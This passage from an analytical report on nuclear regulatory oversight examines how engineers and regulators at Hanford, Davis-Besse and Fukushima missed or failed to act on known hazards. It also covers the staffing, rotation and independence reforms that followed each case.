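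The department said it was reviewing the memorandum, was frustrated with the lack of progress, and needed to improve its own oversight. Chu had already assembled a group of outside experts that summer. In a November letter to the Board, posted on the Department of Energy's website, he reported that they had found further issues to analyse. That month the department's enforcement investigators listed possible violations by Bechtel, including some involving corrosion and underground pipes. Bechtel denied that there were serious problems, and Russo blamed "a lack of clear requirements" from the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Possible safety breaches at radioactive waste plant, files show*.

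On 19 December Brunson went further and asked Chu to halt all work on the plant. He wrote that quality was so uncertain throughout that continuing would lead to more safety compromises and rework. He left the department in January 2013. On 16 January Chu and the state's governor announced that construction of the high-level building would speed up again and that they were seeking a way to bypass the pretreatment building, according to Physics Today's *Construction resumes on Hanford nuclear waste treatment plant* (2013). The department, quoted in Cascade PBS's *OK, Hanford* (2013), said it had stopped the work that depended on unsolved problems and could safely continue with the rest.

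Later events partly supported both sides. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2013) confirmed that the department had not ensured that Bechtel sent suppliers' design changes to its own nuclear safety group for review. The audit was narrower than Brunson's 34 examples, but it suggests that his complaint about quality had some basis. But a complete halt would also have stopped the low-activity building, the only part of the plant that now treats waste. A leaked internal review from 2014 counted 362 significant design vulnerabilities in that building, though Bechtel told POGO that fewer than 5 per cent of the review's comments were new and none were major.

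Lack of expertise can't explain much of this. The department's engineers, its laboratory, its university advisers and the Board had all identified the mixing problem. At Naval Reactors, a headquarters engineer with signature authority could have withheld approval until the laboratory answered the question. Bechtel was the design authority at Hanford, and the government engineers' objections went to managers who had a deadline to meet and could overrule them. Work on the affected buildings stopped only when higher officials accepted the objections.

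Authority alone might not have been enough. Even with a veto, Brunson's small division would have faced a half-built plant and waste that nobody fully understood. But the vessels could have been delayed until after the tests if the engineers' doubts had counted as a reason not to proceed.

### Quality staff who answered to the managers they checked

The department also employed quality assurance specialists at Hanford to check that Bechtel's work met the requirements. GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2018) found that they depended on the local office's senior managers, who were also responsible for cost and schedule. Two of the specialists described cases in which those managers had downgraded their findings so that Bechtel could take milder corrective action. A 2017 assessment by the department's headquarters also found that the managers had mischaracterised some findings, so the evidence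 does not come only from staff who had been overruled and may have been biased.

Problems such as parts that did not meet requirements kept recurring. A 2016 review found engineering errors and construction defects that neither Bechtel nor the local office had caught when the work was done. The local office could stop work when problems recurred, but did not because its managers trusted Bechtel's improvement plan. Some of the plan's key activities might still have been incomplete at that point, and the office could not verify them until the end of the year.

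GAO wanted the quality staff to be independent of the local office's senior managers, and it believes the department has achieved this. In 2018 the department rewrote the document that sets out who does what. The following year it hired a contractor to assess the arrangement, and the contractor concluded that the quality staff had adequate procedures and enough knowledge to do their jobs. But the complaint had not been about knowledge, and good procedures don't show that a manager has stopped downgrading findings. More convincingly, quality staff said they had used a new stop-work procedure in a real case and found it effective. GAO still lists as open its recommendation that Bechtel determine the full extent of the plant's quality problems.

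GAO's July 2024 audit examined the managers above the quality staff. It found that the cleanup office did not consistently assess its own oversight or its part in failed projects, since most of its reviews looked at the contractors. At Hanford, Bechtel's system for tracking cost and schedule had failed to meet the minimum requirements for 26 of 32 industry guidelines in 2019. Officials said in March 2024 that all corrections were complete, but the project was still measuring its progress against an outdated baseline. The department had also requested large funding increases to design and build the high-level waste building before it had chosen a treatment method. Officials replied that some of the work would be needed whatever method they chose, which is much the same argument the department made in 2000 for starting early.

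### What is running in 2026

The low-activity building began turning waste into glass in October 2025. A much smaller system beside the tanks removes the caesium first, in place of the pretreatment building. By June 2026 the plant had treated 115,000 gallons, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster*. Its best month was May, with 30,000 gallons, and it has to reach 170,000 gallons a month by October 2028. Workers had not yet managed to run both melters at once, partly because more oxygen than expected was leaking in.

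Even at full speed the building will treat only 40 to 50 per cent of the low-activity waste, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford nuclear cleanup gets federal budget bump* (2026). The department wants to mix some of the rest with a cement-like grout and send it out of state. Washington's regulators have agreed to this for some tanks, but in May they objected to doing the same with the waste that feeds the glass plant. The department went ahead in August with a Hanford Site permit proposal to use both methods.

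The high-level waste building could open in the 2030s. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff found progress on controlling hydrogen and made seven further observations in *Review of the Preliminary Documented Safety Analysis for the High-Level Waste Facility* (2022). The pretreatment building, for which Bechtel designed most of the disputed mixing system, has not treated any waste.

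## Davis-Besse: an expert regulator that missed a corroding reactor

Hanford's engineers saw faults but could not stop the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, can order a reactor to shut down. It employs many engineers and had about 2,900 staff in 2004. Its resident inspectors work full-time at the plants, usually at least two to a site. Even so, the agency failed for at least four years to notice a hole growing in the top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio.

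### The hole in the vessel head

FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A thick steel vessel holds the fuel and water under high pressure. Its lid, the vessel head, is 18 feet across and weighs 80 tons. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head so that control rods can reach the fuel.

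The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years in hot water. A long crack in nozzle 3 let water seep out onto the top of the head. Engineers at the plant and the agency expected any leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry boric acid, which does little damage. Some of the acid evidently stayed wet under the deposits, became more concentrated and dissolved the steel.

In March 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzles when nozzle 3 tipped over as they withdrew a cutting machine. They examined the metal around it and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. According to the task force summary in NRC (2002), the acid had gone through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, to hold in the water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack.

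If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water. Emergency systems would then have had to keep the fuel cool, and if they had failed, the fuel would probably have melted and released radioactive material. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) gives the agency's preliminary estimate that the lining could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, though how fast the corrosion and cracks would have grown was very uncertain. FirstEnergy installed a new reactor head, replaced the plant's managers, and restarted the reactor in March 2004. The shutdown and repairs cost the company about $640 million.

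### What the inspectors saw

The agency's inspectors knew about several signs of a leak. Until mid-1998 the reactor lost no more than about 0.06 gallons a minute from unidentified leaks. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mainly because of a faulty valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25, several times its old level. Inspectors did not pursue the increase because the legal limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the crack beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

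Boric acid was also spreading through the building around the reactor. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the air coolers there, but it cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters started to collect dark rust particles, which meant carbon steel was corroding somewhere. The agency's inspection reports mentioned this and praised the company's efforts to explain it.

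A FirstEnergy official said that during the spring 2000 refuelling shutdown he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector told GAO he did not remember seeing it but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought the rust significant at the time and would have assumed the company would clean the head before restarting. The task force concluded that the senior resident inspector had known of the deposits but had not told his supervisor or followed up.

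FirstEnergy recorded the cleaning of the reactor head as complete, but it had not finished the work. Inspectors could have asked for the company's videos of the head, which showed heavy deposits. Instead, they relied on the company's account of work they had not watched, the same situation Crawford had warned about at the weapons plants.

From spring 2000, new rules made the warning signs easier to miss by keeping minor issues out of the agency's inspection reports. The reports stopped discussing the leak because it was within the limit. Every rating Davis-Besse received under the new system was green, the best grade, until workers found the hole.

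### What other people in the agency knew

Specialists could have told the inspectors what rust on a vessel head might mean. Plants had reported corrosion from boric acid for more than thirty years. In 1987 workers at the Turkey Point plant in Florida removed about 500 pounds of acid from a vessel head and found serious damage to the bolts that held it down. The company had put off the repair for months because it assumed the corrosion would be negligible. Laboratory tests had shown that the acid could remove 4 inches of steel a year, fast enough to corrode through the head at Davis-Besse in under two years.

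The agency had repeatedly written to plant owners about boric acid, but the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the reactor head in 2000 told GAO that he did not know of these bulletins and letters. The resident inspectors had not been trained on the subject either, according to draft working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). The notes also record that one resident inspector had a background in materials, so general knowledge of the field was not enough.

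One group of specialists judged whether a cracked nozzle would break, and concluded that cracks running along its length were not urgent. Other people dealt with boric acid. Nobody combined the two groups' work, although the reactor's manufacturer had considered both problems together in 1993 and estimated that its plants could run safely for at least six years with an undetected leak. The agency accepted the industry's view that inspections would find a leak long before it did much damage, without checking how well those inspections worked. Nozzle 3 leaked for about six to eight years. The manufacturer's estimate may have been reasonable, but it was useful only if somebody noticed when the leak began.

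French regulators responded more strictly to similar evidence. After finding a cracked nozzle at the Bugey plant in 1991, they required workers to remove the insulation and inspect the nozzles at every refuelling. These frequent inspections cost so much that companies in France began replacing vessel heads. American staff knew about this and thought it an overreaction, according to the draft notes. Both countries had competent engineers, but the French were unwilling to tolerate cracks whose consequences they could not predict well. Naval Reactors was similarly unwilling to tolerate departures from its requirements.

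In 1999 the agency had also closed its office for studying operating experience, meaning faults and accidents at working plants, which had about 33 staff. GAO found that the office had not flagged boric acid as a major concern, so keeping it open probably would not have helped inspectors learn about old cases such as Turkey Point unless its staff had changed their view of the risk.

### Vacant posts and changing managers

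The task force's draft notes list these gaps in staffing, and GAO supplies the dates for the project engineer:

- For about a year in 1999, the plant had one resident inspector instead of two.
- The regional office had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse from June 1997 to June 1998, apart from one month, or from September 1999 to May 2000.
- Nine project managers at headquarters handled the plant in ten years, an average of little more than a year each.

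The project engineer position was vacant for the second time during the spring 2000 shutdown, when the photographs were available. The regional office was also busy with two troubled plants, Clinton and D.C. Cook, and regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. Plants with that reputation received less attention at regional meetings.

These gaps probably made it harder to notice a slow change, but the task force's leader, Art Howell, told the commissioners that a direct causal link to the failure was very hard to establish (NRC 2003). Many regional and headquarters staff had known about the symptoms and misjudged them. An extra inspector with the same beliefs about dry boric acid might have misjudged them too. GAO also doubted that filling the posts would have been enough, because a plant produces several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can follow up only a few.

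The company lacked continuity as well. At each of three successive refuelling shutdowns, a different engineer was responsible for cleaning and inspecting the head. In 1996 one of them wrote that the remaining deposits could be hiding leaks, and recommended cutting better access holes in the structure around the head. FirstEnergy had been putting off that change since the early 1990s, largely because of the cost. In 2000 engineers argued vigorously with senior managers for more cleaning before the restart. The company did some, but restarted the reactor with acid still on the head. Its quality auditors then listed the cleaning as a strength.

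A second inspector who had been there in 1996 might have asked what happened to the access holes. But FirstEnergy's managers had heard the warning from their own engineers and restarted the reactor anyway, so they lacked caution as well as knowledge.

### The shutdown order of autumn 2001

In early 2001 staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. These cracks were more dangerous than lengthwise ones because they could make a nozzle snap off and shoot out of the head. In August the agency asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why waiting was safe. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling in the spring.

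The agency's staff were doubtful. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. In September the staff found that Davis-Besse failed four of five safety principles. They drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December and sent it to the commissioners in November.

FirstEnergy then offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February and run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then. It also promised that an operator would be ready to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke. NRC managers accepted within days and dropped the order. They later learned that the operator would have other duties. One official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack.

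Part of the case for waiting was a calculation of risk. The staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a leak. FirstEnergy put the chance that such a leak would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054,

or about 1 in 18,500 per year. Davis-Besse's estimated risk from all other causes was about the same, so the cracks roughly doubled it. For the seven extra weeks the agency calculated a risk of about 1 in 200,000. (A simple proportion of the yearly figure gives about 1 in 140,000.)

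GAO's consultants thought the risk estimate was much too low because it left out corrosion. Even so, it was about five times the yearly increase that the agency would normally allow in a licence change and ten times the guideline for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits. Agency officials replied that seven weeks was a short time and that they had accepted higher temporary risks at other plants.

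The agency's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought that staff were demanding absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant. GAO pointed out that the agency could get proof of a leak only by shutting the reactor down to look.

Richard Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He argued that safety came first and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that nothing ruled out seven more weeks of operation. The August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The cracks that workers eventually found were within the range the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate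 danger. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by a hole that nobody knew about at the time. He conceded that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises.

The staff were less united than that summary suggests. The task force's draft notes list a vote, taken after staff watched videos of the reactor head, in which three people favoured a shutdown and ten or more favoured continued operation. GAO found that some staff worried about waiting, but that none told managers a nozzle was likely to break off. Both accounts could be true if the doubters were uneasy about the evidence but did not specifically predict a failure.

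NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, said the inspection had vindicated the staff who wanted an earlier shutdown. The inspection did show that the nozzles had cracked, but Meserve was right that the cracks were no worse than expected. His defence is weaker on corrosion. The agency couldn't have known about the hole, but it had the French experience, the laboratory results and years of rust in the filters, and could have included corrosion in the estimate. GAO did not necessarily disagree with the final decision, and mainly objected to how the agency had made it.

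The NRC had the authority that Hanford's engineers lacked, but was reluctant to use it. It had ordered an operating power plant to shut only once, in 1987, after control room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania fell asleep on duty.

### Seven years at one site

A resident inspector may stay at one plant for at most seven years. The NRC created the resident programme in 1978 and originally moved inspectors after five years. NRC (1997) staff said that the five-year rule appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but they planned to try seven years to better balance objectivity and experience.

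The rule guards against both regulatory capture and habit. At Davis-Besse, inspectors watched FirstEnergy change clogged filters so often that it came to seem like ordinary maintenance. A newcomer from another plant might have asked why this one needed so many. According to the task force's notes, the senior resident had experience only with Davis-Besse's containment building, so he had little to compare it with.

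But a newcomer doesn't know what the leak rate was three years earlier. A plant that runs for forty years also needs at least six successive inspectors in each post, so the handovers matter. NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) describes how outgoing inspectors should pass on their duties and knowledge of the site. Under the rules in NRC (2026), inspectors at nuclear fuel plants, which are not reactors, normally overlap with their successors for about three months. They also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, which gives them some of the benefit of moving without losing local knowledge.

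The seven-year limit can't explain much of what went wrong at Davis-Besse. It applies to resident inspectors, but turnover was fastest among headquarters managers, and the vacant posts were vacant because the agency failed to replace people. Statistical studies are needed to show whether inspectors generally do better or worse with longer service.

The next inspector's background also matters, because moving inspectors between different types of reactor wastes experience without making anyone more independent. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a former instructor at the agency's training centre recalled a recruit with thirty years' experience of pressurised water reactors. The agency assigned him to boiling water reactors, the other main American type. In a survey quoted in the same article, 19 per cent of respondents did not feel that the agency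 properly considered people's expertise when it assigned them to sites.

### What the agency changed

The agency rejected two of the task force's 51 recommendations. It required much more thorough examinations of vessel heads and trained its inspectors on boric acid and cracking. Inspectors also had to read all of a plant's problem reports and look for trends over five years, which might have alerted them to the problem with the filters. GAO expected the new examinations and the checks on how companies fix problems to add at least 200 inspection hours per reactor each year.

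The agency started to measure how often permanent resident inspector posts were filled. Boger (2004), in *Closeout of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendation 3.3.5(3)*, set a target of 90 per cent across the programme and required a separate evaluation of any site that fell below it. This would have drawn attention to Davis-Besse's single inspector in 1999, but it did not cover headquarters managers.

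The agency also created a central clearinghouse for operating experience but budgeted only three extra staff for it, compared with 33 in the office it had closed. Other offices were supposed to do much of the work.

The NRC rejected two of GAO's recommendations, which were to write guidance on when to shut down a plant and to develop a way to assess safety culture, meaning whether a company's managers put safety before production. It replied that its existing guidance was sufficient and that judging a company's management was not a regulator's job. The second objection is reasonable if it means that inspectors should not run plants. But at Davis-Besse the inspectors missed managers' habit of restarting the reactor with known leaks, and regulators in several other countries, including Finland and Canada, already looked at safety culture.

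GAO also worried that the agency would forget what it had learned. Reviews after problems at three other plants had already found weaknesses in inspectors' training and in how they shared information. At a 2005 meeting of the commissioners, one speaker said that the lessons had become institutional (NRC 2005). The agency was also about to pilot a programme for tracking its own corrective actions, close to something GAO had asked for.

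### Staff losses and reform in 2025 and 2026

The agency had about 2,800 staff at the start of 2025 and lost more than 500 of them that year, nearly one in five. Many were senior experts. The Department of Energy's cleanup office lost a larger share of its staff, but the agency oversees every commercial power reactor in the country.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within eighteen months. The order also directed it to rewrite its regulations and cut staff, though teams that license new reactors could grow. In June he removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. Hanson said his removal was contrary to law and long-standing practice for independent agencies. The White House said organisations are more effective when their leaders work toward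 the same goals.

Supporters of the reform argue that the agency has guarded against remote risks while ignoring the downsides of not building reactors. According to the executive order, the United States has completed only two of the reactors that the agency has authorised since 1978. The order also criticised charging applicants by the hour, which gives the agency little reason to work quickly. In 2024, Congress had already passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, that told the agency to work more efficiently. Slow regulation can also harm health if coal plants supply the power instead.

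Davis-Besse lends some support to the case for cutting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and requirements. The agency had slightly more staff then than at the start of 2025, and it still missed the corrosion in the reactor vessel head. Its inspectors had more paperwork than they could read, so trimming trivial requirements could leave them more time to look for corrosion.

Critics, including former chairs of the agency, say that the cuts and the White House's control endanger its independence. A commissioner whom the President can fire at any time has more reason to hesitate before closing an expensive plant. In 2002, when nobody was threatening the commissioners' jobs, the inspector general already suspected that financial concerns had influenced the agency.

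The late 1990s are also an uncomfortable precedent for the cuts. The agency was then trying to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry and concentrate on the largest risks. Between 1995 and 2001 its inspection hours fell by more than a third. It closed the operating experience office and dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion control programmes, which it had rarely used because other work took priority. Each step had a sensible reason, but together they left fewer people likely to recognise that a clogged filter could be a sign of a cracked nozzle.

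Which people left matters more here than the total number of staff. Long-serving specialists are the most likely to remember an old case such as Turkey Point, and new licensing staff can't quickly replace that knowledge. A searchable archive could replace some of it, but an inspector has to suspect a problem before searching the archive.

Licensing and inspection are partly separate jobs, so the NRC could speed up licensing without weakening inspection if it keeps enough experienced people for both. *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) requires the NRC's regional offices to collect data on whether the agency can hire and keep resident inspectors. The programme does not cover the headquarters specialists to whom an inspector might send a photograph of a rusty vessel head.

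## Fukushima: a regulator whose officials changed posts

Most officials at the agency that regulated Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station changed posts after two or three years, and could be moved anywhere in the ministry that promoted nuclear power. American resident inspectors, by comparison, can stay at a plant for up to seven years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

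Two official inquiries reported in 2012, and both thought the regulator had failed. Parliament created one and gave it power to demand documents. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), this commission put most weight on the regulator's closeness to the industry. The Cabinet appointed the other, the Investigation Committee, which covered the regulators in a chapter titled *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* and put most weight on their shortage of time and specialists.

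### A safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in January 2001 as part of the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It had 625 staff, of whom about 260 worked on nuclear safety, nearly twice as many as before the reorganisation. Many new recruits had been engineers at reactor manufacturers or had served in the armed forces. NISA also regulated other industries, so its leaders might also have to investigate an accident with a gas water heater.

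The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body with five commissioners and about 100 staff, wrote the guides for judging reactors and checked NISA's work. To avoid duplicating the guides, NISA wrote none of its own and waited for the Commission to finish. Revising the guide on earthquakes took more than five years. In 1979 the Commission began revising its guide on where to build reactors, and it never finished. Until 2005 the experts on its committees had no fixed terms, and some chaired a committee for many years. Japan therefore had long-serving nuclear experts, but they sat on committees without deadlines and did not run the inspections.

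NISA relied on a support organisation, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for technical knowledge. JNES staff sometimes took NISA's place at meetings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that sets nuclear safety standards. After a tsunami flooded a nuclear plant in India in 2004, JNES and two Japanese professors took a leading part in writing the IAEA's new guide on floods. The Investigation Committee found no evidence that NISA had wanted JNES to do this.

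A 2010 draft of the guide suggested waterproofing as an extra defence behind sea walls and warned about floating debris. According to a JNES employee, the people responsible at JNES and NISA ignored those passages. Some of the world's leading tsunami specialists were helping JNES, but NISA's officials were the ones who could have ordered a Japanese company to waterproof its generator rooms.

### Two or three years in a post

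NISA hired some specialists directly in mid-career. The ministry hired the other administrators and engineers and moved them between posts every two or three years, to give them varied experience and find out what suited them. The Investigation Committee concluded that these moves made it hard to develop specialised technical ability. The ministry promoted within the agency people who showed an aptitude for NISA's work, but this was not enough to solve the problem.

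A 2009 Cabinet policy told ministries to give officials varied work and to prevent the harm that can come from keeping one person in the same post for a long time. American inspectors who reach the time limit at one plant can move to another and remain regulators. Rotation at NISA might have kept officials from growing too friendly with one company, but it did little to protect them from the ministry's interest in nuclear power, because their next post and promotion depended on the ministry.

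The IAEA had noticed the problem by 2007, when a team of foreign regulators reviewed NISA at Japan's invitation and advised it to consider a different pattern of rotation, particularly for senior managers. The team thought two or three years was probably too short for officials to build the skills that continuous regulatory work requires. It also judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and asked only that the law make this clearer, but the parliamentary commission later called NISA's independence a mockery.

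NISA invited the IAEA back to check on progress in February 2010, then asked for a postponement. An official told the committee that NISA had spent most of its time dealing with the July 2007 earthquake, which had damaged the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station, and had made little progress. NISA wanted to be confident of its answers before the reviewers returned. It had sent no new invitation by March 2011.

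### The 15.7-metre wave

The main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood about 10 metres above sea level. In July 2002 a government research body concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast, and cause a large tsunami. This included the area off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record.

Seismologists disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. One, Kunihiko Shimazaki, argued that the historical record was too short to rule it out. Others thought these earthquakes happened only in certain places, and a government disaster panel left the Fukushima case out of its planning. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had also assumed no such earthquake there in a method it published earlier in 2002, which power companies used to set the wave height their plants had to withstand.

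In September 2006, after the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide, NISA told the companies to recheck their reactors, including against any tsunami that was reasonably possible, even if very unlikely. According to the National Diet's commission, NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), both knew from that year that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all electrical power.

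Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses court testimony to reconstruct the company's internal decisions. By the end of 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers had decided to use the 2002 assessment. In spring 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, and the engineers began studying a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would keep the old assumption while it asked the civil engineering society to research the question. Makoto Takao, who led the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". Another manager saw the decision as "buying time". The engineers proposed a cross-departmental team in 2009, and managers rejected that too.

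The managers had reasons for waiting. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later ran the plant during the accident, thought a design needed a firmer basis than an academic's view that something was possible. TEPCO has described the 2008 figures as trial calculations based on hypothetical assumptions, because nobody had settled on a model of where and how such an earthquake would start. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld Muto's acquittal in 2025. But one of Takao's engineers testified that he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the 2002 assessment, and he expected further research to show that some protection was needed anyway. TEPCO could also have taken cheaper steps while it waited, such as waterproofing rooms or storing batteries on higher ground, without knowing the proper height for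 a sea wall.

TEPCO had also estimated the probability of a tsunami higher than the plant's design allowed for. The answer was around 1 in 10,000 per year, and TEPCO concluded that this added little to the risk of damage to a reactor core. Estimates of core damage from faults inside Japanese plants were around 1 in 1,000,000 per year. If *c* is the chance that an excessive tsunami would damage the core, the yearly risk from tsunamis is

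0.0001 × *c*,

which is below 0.000001 only if *c* is less than 1 in 100. Some waves just above the design height might have done little harm. But TEPCO and NISA knew that a wave of that kind could disable the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling, so they would have needed strong evidence for so low a value of *c*. An engineer at the regulator with some training in risk could have raised this objection in an afternoon.

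NISA had the authority to demand protection against tsunamis and knew that TEPCO had prepared none, but it gave no specific instructions. It had accepted the civil engineering society's method as a standard without examining it, although the power companies had been improperly involved in producing it. In 2009 it accepted an interim recheck of one reactor that covered earthquake resistance for the reactor building and seven other important items. TEPCO left tsunamis for the final report, due that June, and then postponed that report to January 2016 on its own authority. NISA published nothing about its evaluations of tsunami defences and kept no records of them, so outside seismologists could not challenge them.

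TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. At Hanford, managers had overruled the government engineers who saw the problem. The engineers who saw the danger at Fukushima worked for the plant's owner, and for more than two years the regulator did not know what they had calculated. A regulator with its own tsunami specialists could have commissioned the same calculation, since the 2002 assessment was public.

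### What NISA's staff did during the accident

The tsunami struck soon after 15:30. At about 17:42 the trade minister asked the Prime Minister, Naoto Kan, to declare a nuclear emergency. NISA staff came with the minister and brought a second document, which would have given some of Kan's powers to an emergency team near the plant, but they missed the chance to get Kan's approval. The team repeatedly asked about the document, but NISA never completed the procedure, and the team went ahead as if it had the powers. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* suggests that the staff may not have understood that getting Kan's approval was their job.

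NISA also struggled to get information from TEPCO, and at first it could not send the Prime Minister's office anyone with enough expertise to explain how the accident might develop. Kan and his advisers came to distrust both organisations and began dealing with the plant directly. On the second day Kan flew there, which took up the time of people who were trying to cool the reactors. NISA had a computer system for predicting how radioactive material would spread, but did not use its results to plan evacuations because it did not know how much the reactors were releasing. It had nobody working full-time on receiving foreign aid, so it was slow to accept supplies.

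TEPCO's staff knew much more about the reactors than the regulator's officials did, but they also made serious mistakes. The committee found that they understood their equipment as well as the manufacturer's engineers did, yet they misjudged whether an emergency cooling system at the first reactor was working. TEPCO had no manual or training for running that system during a total loss of power. Technical expertise helps less in an emergency that nobody has practised for, and a regulator can require that practice.

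A better-qualified NISA could have given Kan a clearer picture and perhaps made the evacuation more orderly, but it probably could not have saved the reactors by then. The parliamentary commission concluded that, given the lack of preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost power.

### Ignorance or capture

NISA's inaction before 2011 has two main explanations. Its officials may have known too little to see the danger or to argue with the companies, or they may have known enough and served the industry's interests anyway, which is regulatory capture. The National Diet's commission linked the two: "The lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'". Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who had chaired the commission, and Ninomiya later repeated the diagnosis of capture.

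The commission's best evidence for capture concerns a long loss of all electrical power, which engineers call a station blackout. According to the commission, NISA told the companies that they did not need to plan for one, because it was improbable and other measures were in place, and then asked them to write the justification. A lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why NISA reached its conclusion before seeing the reasons for it, though the request also suggests that NISA could not easily have written a convincing justification itself. The commission had to use its legal powers to get this evidence.

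The industry had a clear motive to resist new requirements, which could mean expensive changes to old reactors. Admitting that the existing rules were too weak could also help opponents who were suing to close those reactors. When regulators began moving to require measures against severe accidents in 2010, the power companies' association lobbied to slow the process. The government also feared lawsuits, because it had told courts that the existing rules made reactors safe.

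Ignorance better explains other evidence. NISA's officials had little time in any one post to learn enough about tsunamis to challenge the civil engineering society's method. Their lack of knowledge showed again when the Prime Minister wanted explanations. Separating specialists into groups also contributed, as it had at Davis-Besse. Earthquake experts and reactor systems experts sat on different review panels, and the systems experts assumed that no earthquake they needed to consider would break important equipment.

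The Investigation Committee gave more weight to NISA's excessive workload. Its staff had to deal with falsified inspection records at TEPCO in 2002, a fatal pipe rupture in 2004, and earthquakes that affected power stations in 2005 and 2007. A group studying how to use estimates of risk in regulation stopped work for four years while the agency investigated other falsified records. The committee thought NISA was independent in practice because the Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work. That view is hard to reconcile with the blackout episode. The Nuclear Safety Commission also had to spend its time on urgent cases, and it had been slow to propose stronger emergency plans partly because it feared alarming the public.

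Neither inquiry compared officials who had stayed in nuclear safety with those who were passing through, so nobody knows to what extent longer tours would have helped. The tsunami case gives a partial answer. An official didn't need years of experience to see that a plant was in danger if it had no protection against a wave known to be capable of cutting all its power. NISA's failure to act on what it knew from 2006 therefore looks more like capture, or at least an unwillingness to confront TEPCO. Lack of expertise better explains why NISA had no estimate of its own and accepted the companies' method and timetable. Crawford had predicted that an overseer who can't check a contractor's claims will accept them, and NISA seems to have accepted the claims of an industry it had little wish to challenge.

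Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. This may be part of the explanation, but American inspectors, who worked in a different culture, accepted a company's assurances at Davis-Besse.

### The authority that replaced NISA

In August 2011 the Cabinet decided to take nuclear regulation away from the trade ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, attached to the environment ministry, and replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. Five commissioners run it, and one of the first was Shimazaki, the seismologist who had argued that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. In 2014 the authority absorbed JNES, so the technical specialists and the officials who used their advice then had the same employer.

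The parliamentary commission had recommended a strict no-return rule, barring staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The 2012 law included such a rule but allowed exceptions in special circumstances for the first five years. The government's committee had asked more broadly for working conditions that would attract specialists, long practical training, the prospect of a lifelong career, and exchanges with other agencies and research institutes, including nuclear ones.

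The two proposals are in tension. A no-return rule removes an official's incentive to please the promoting ministry, and it should improve staff continuity because officials have fewer places to go. But it also gives them fewer ways to gain experience outside the regulator, and it may put off recruits who don't want to commit to one small organisation. Naval Reactors could offer its engineers posts in field offices, laboratories and shipyards within a single programme, which a national regulator can't easily match.

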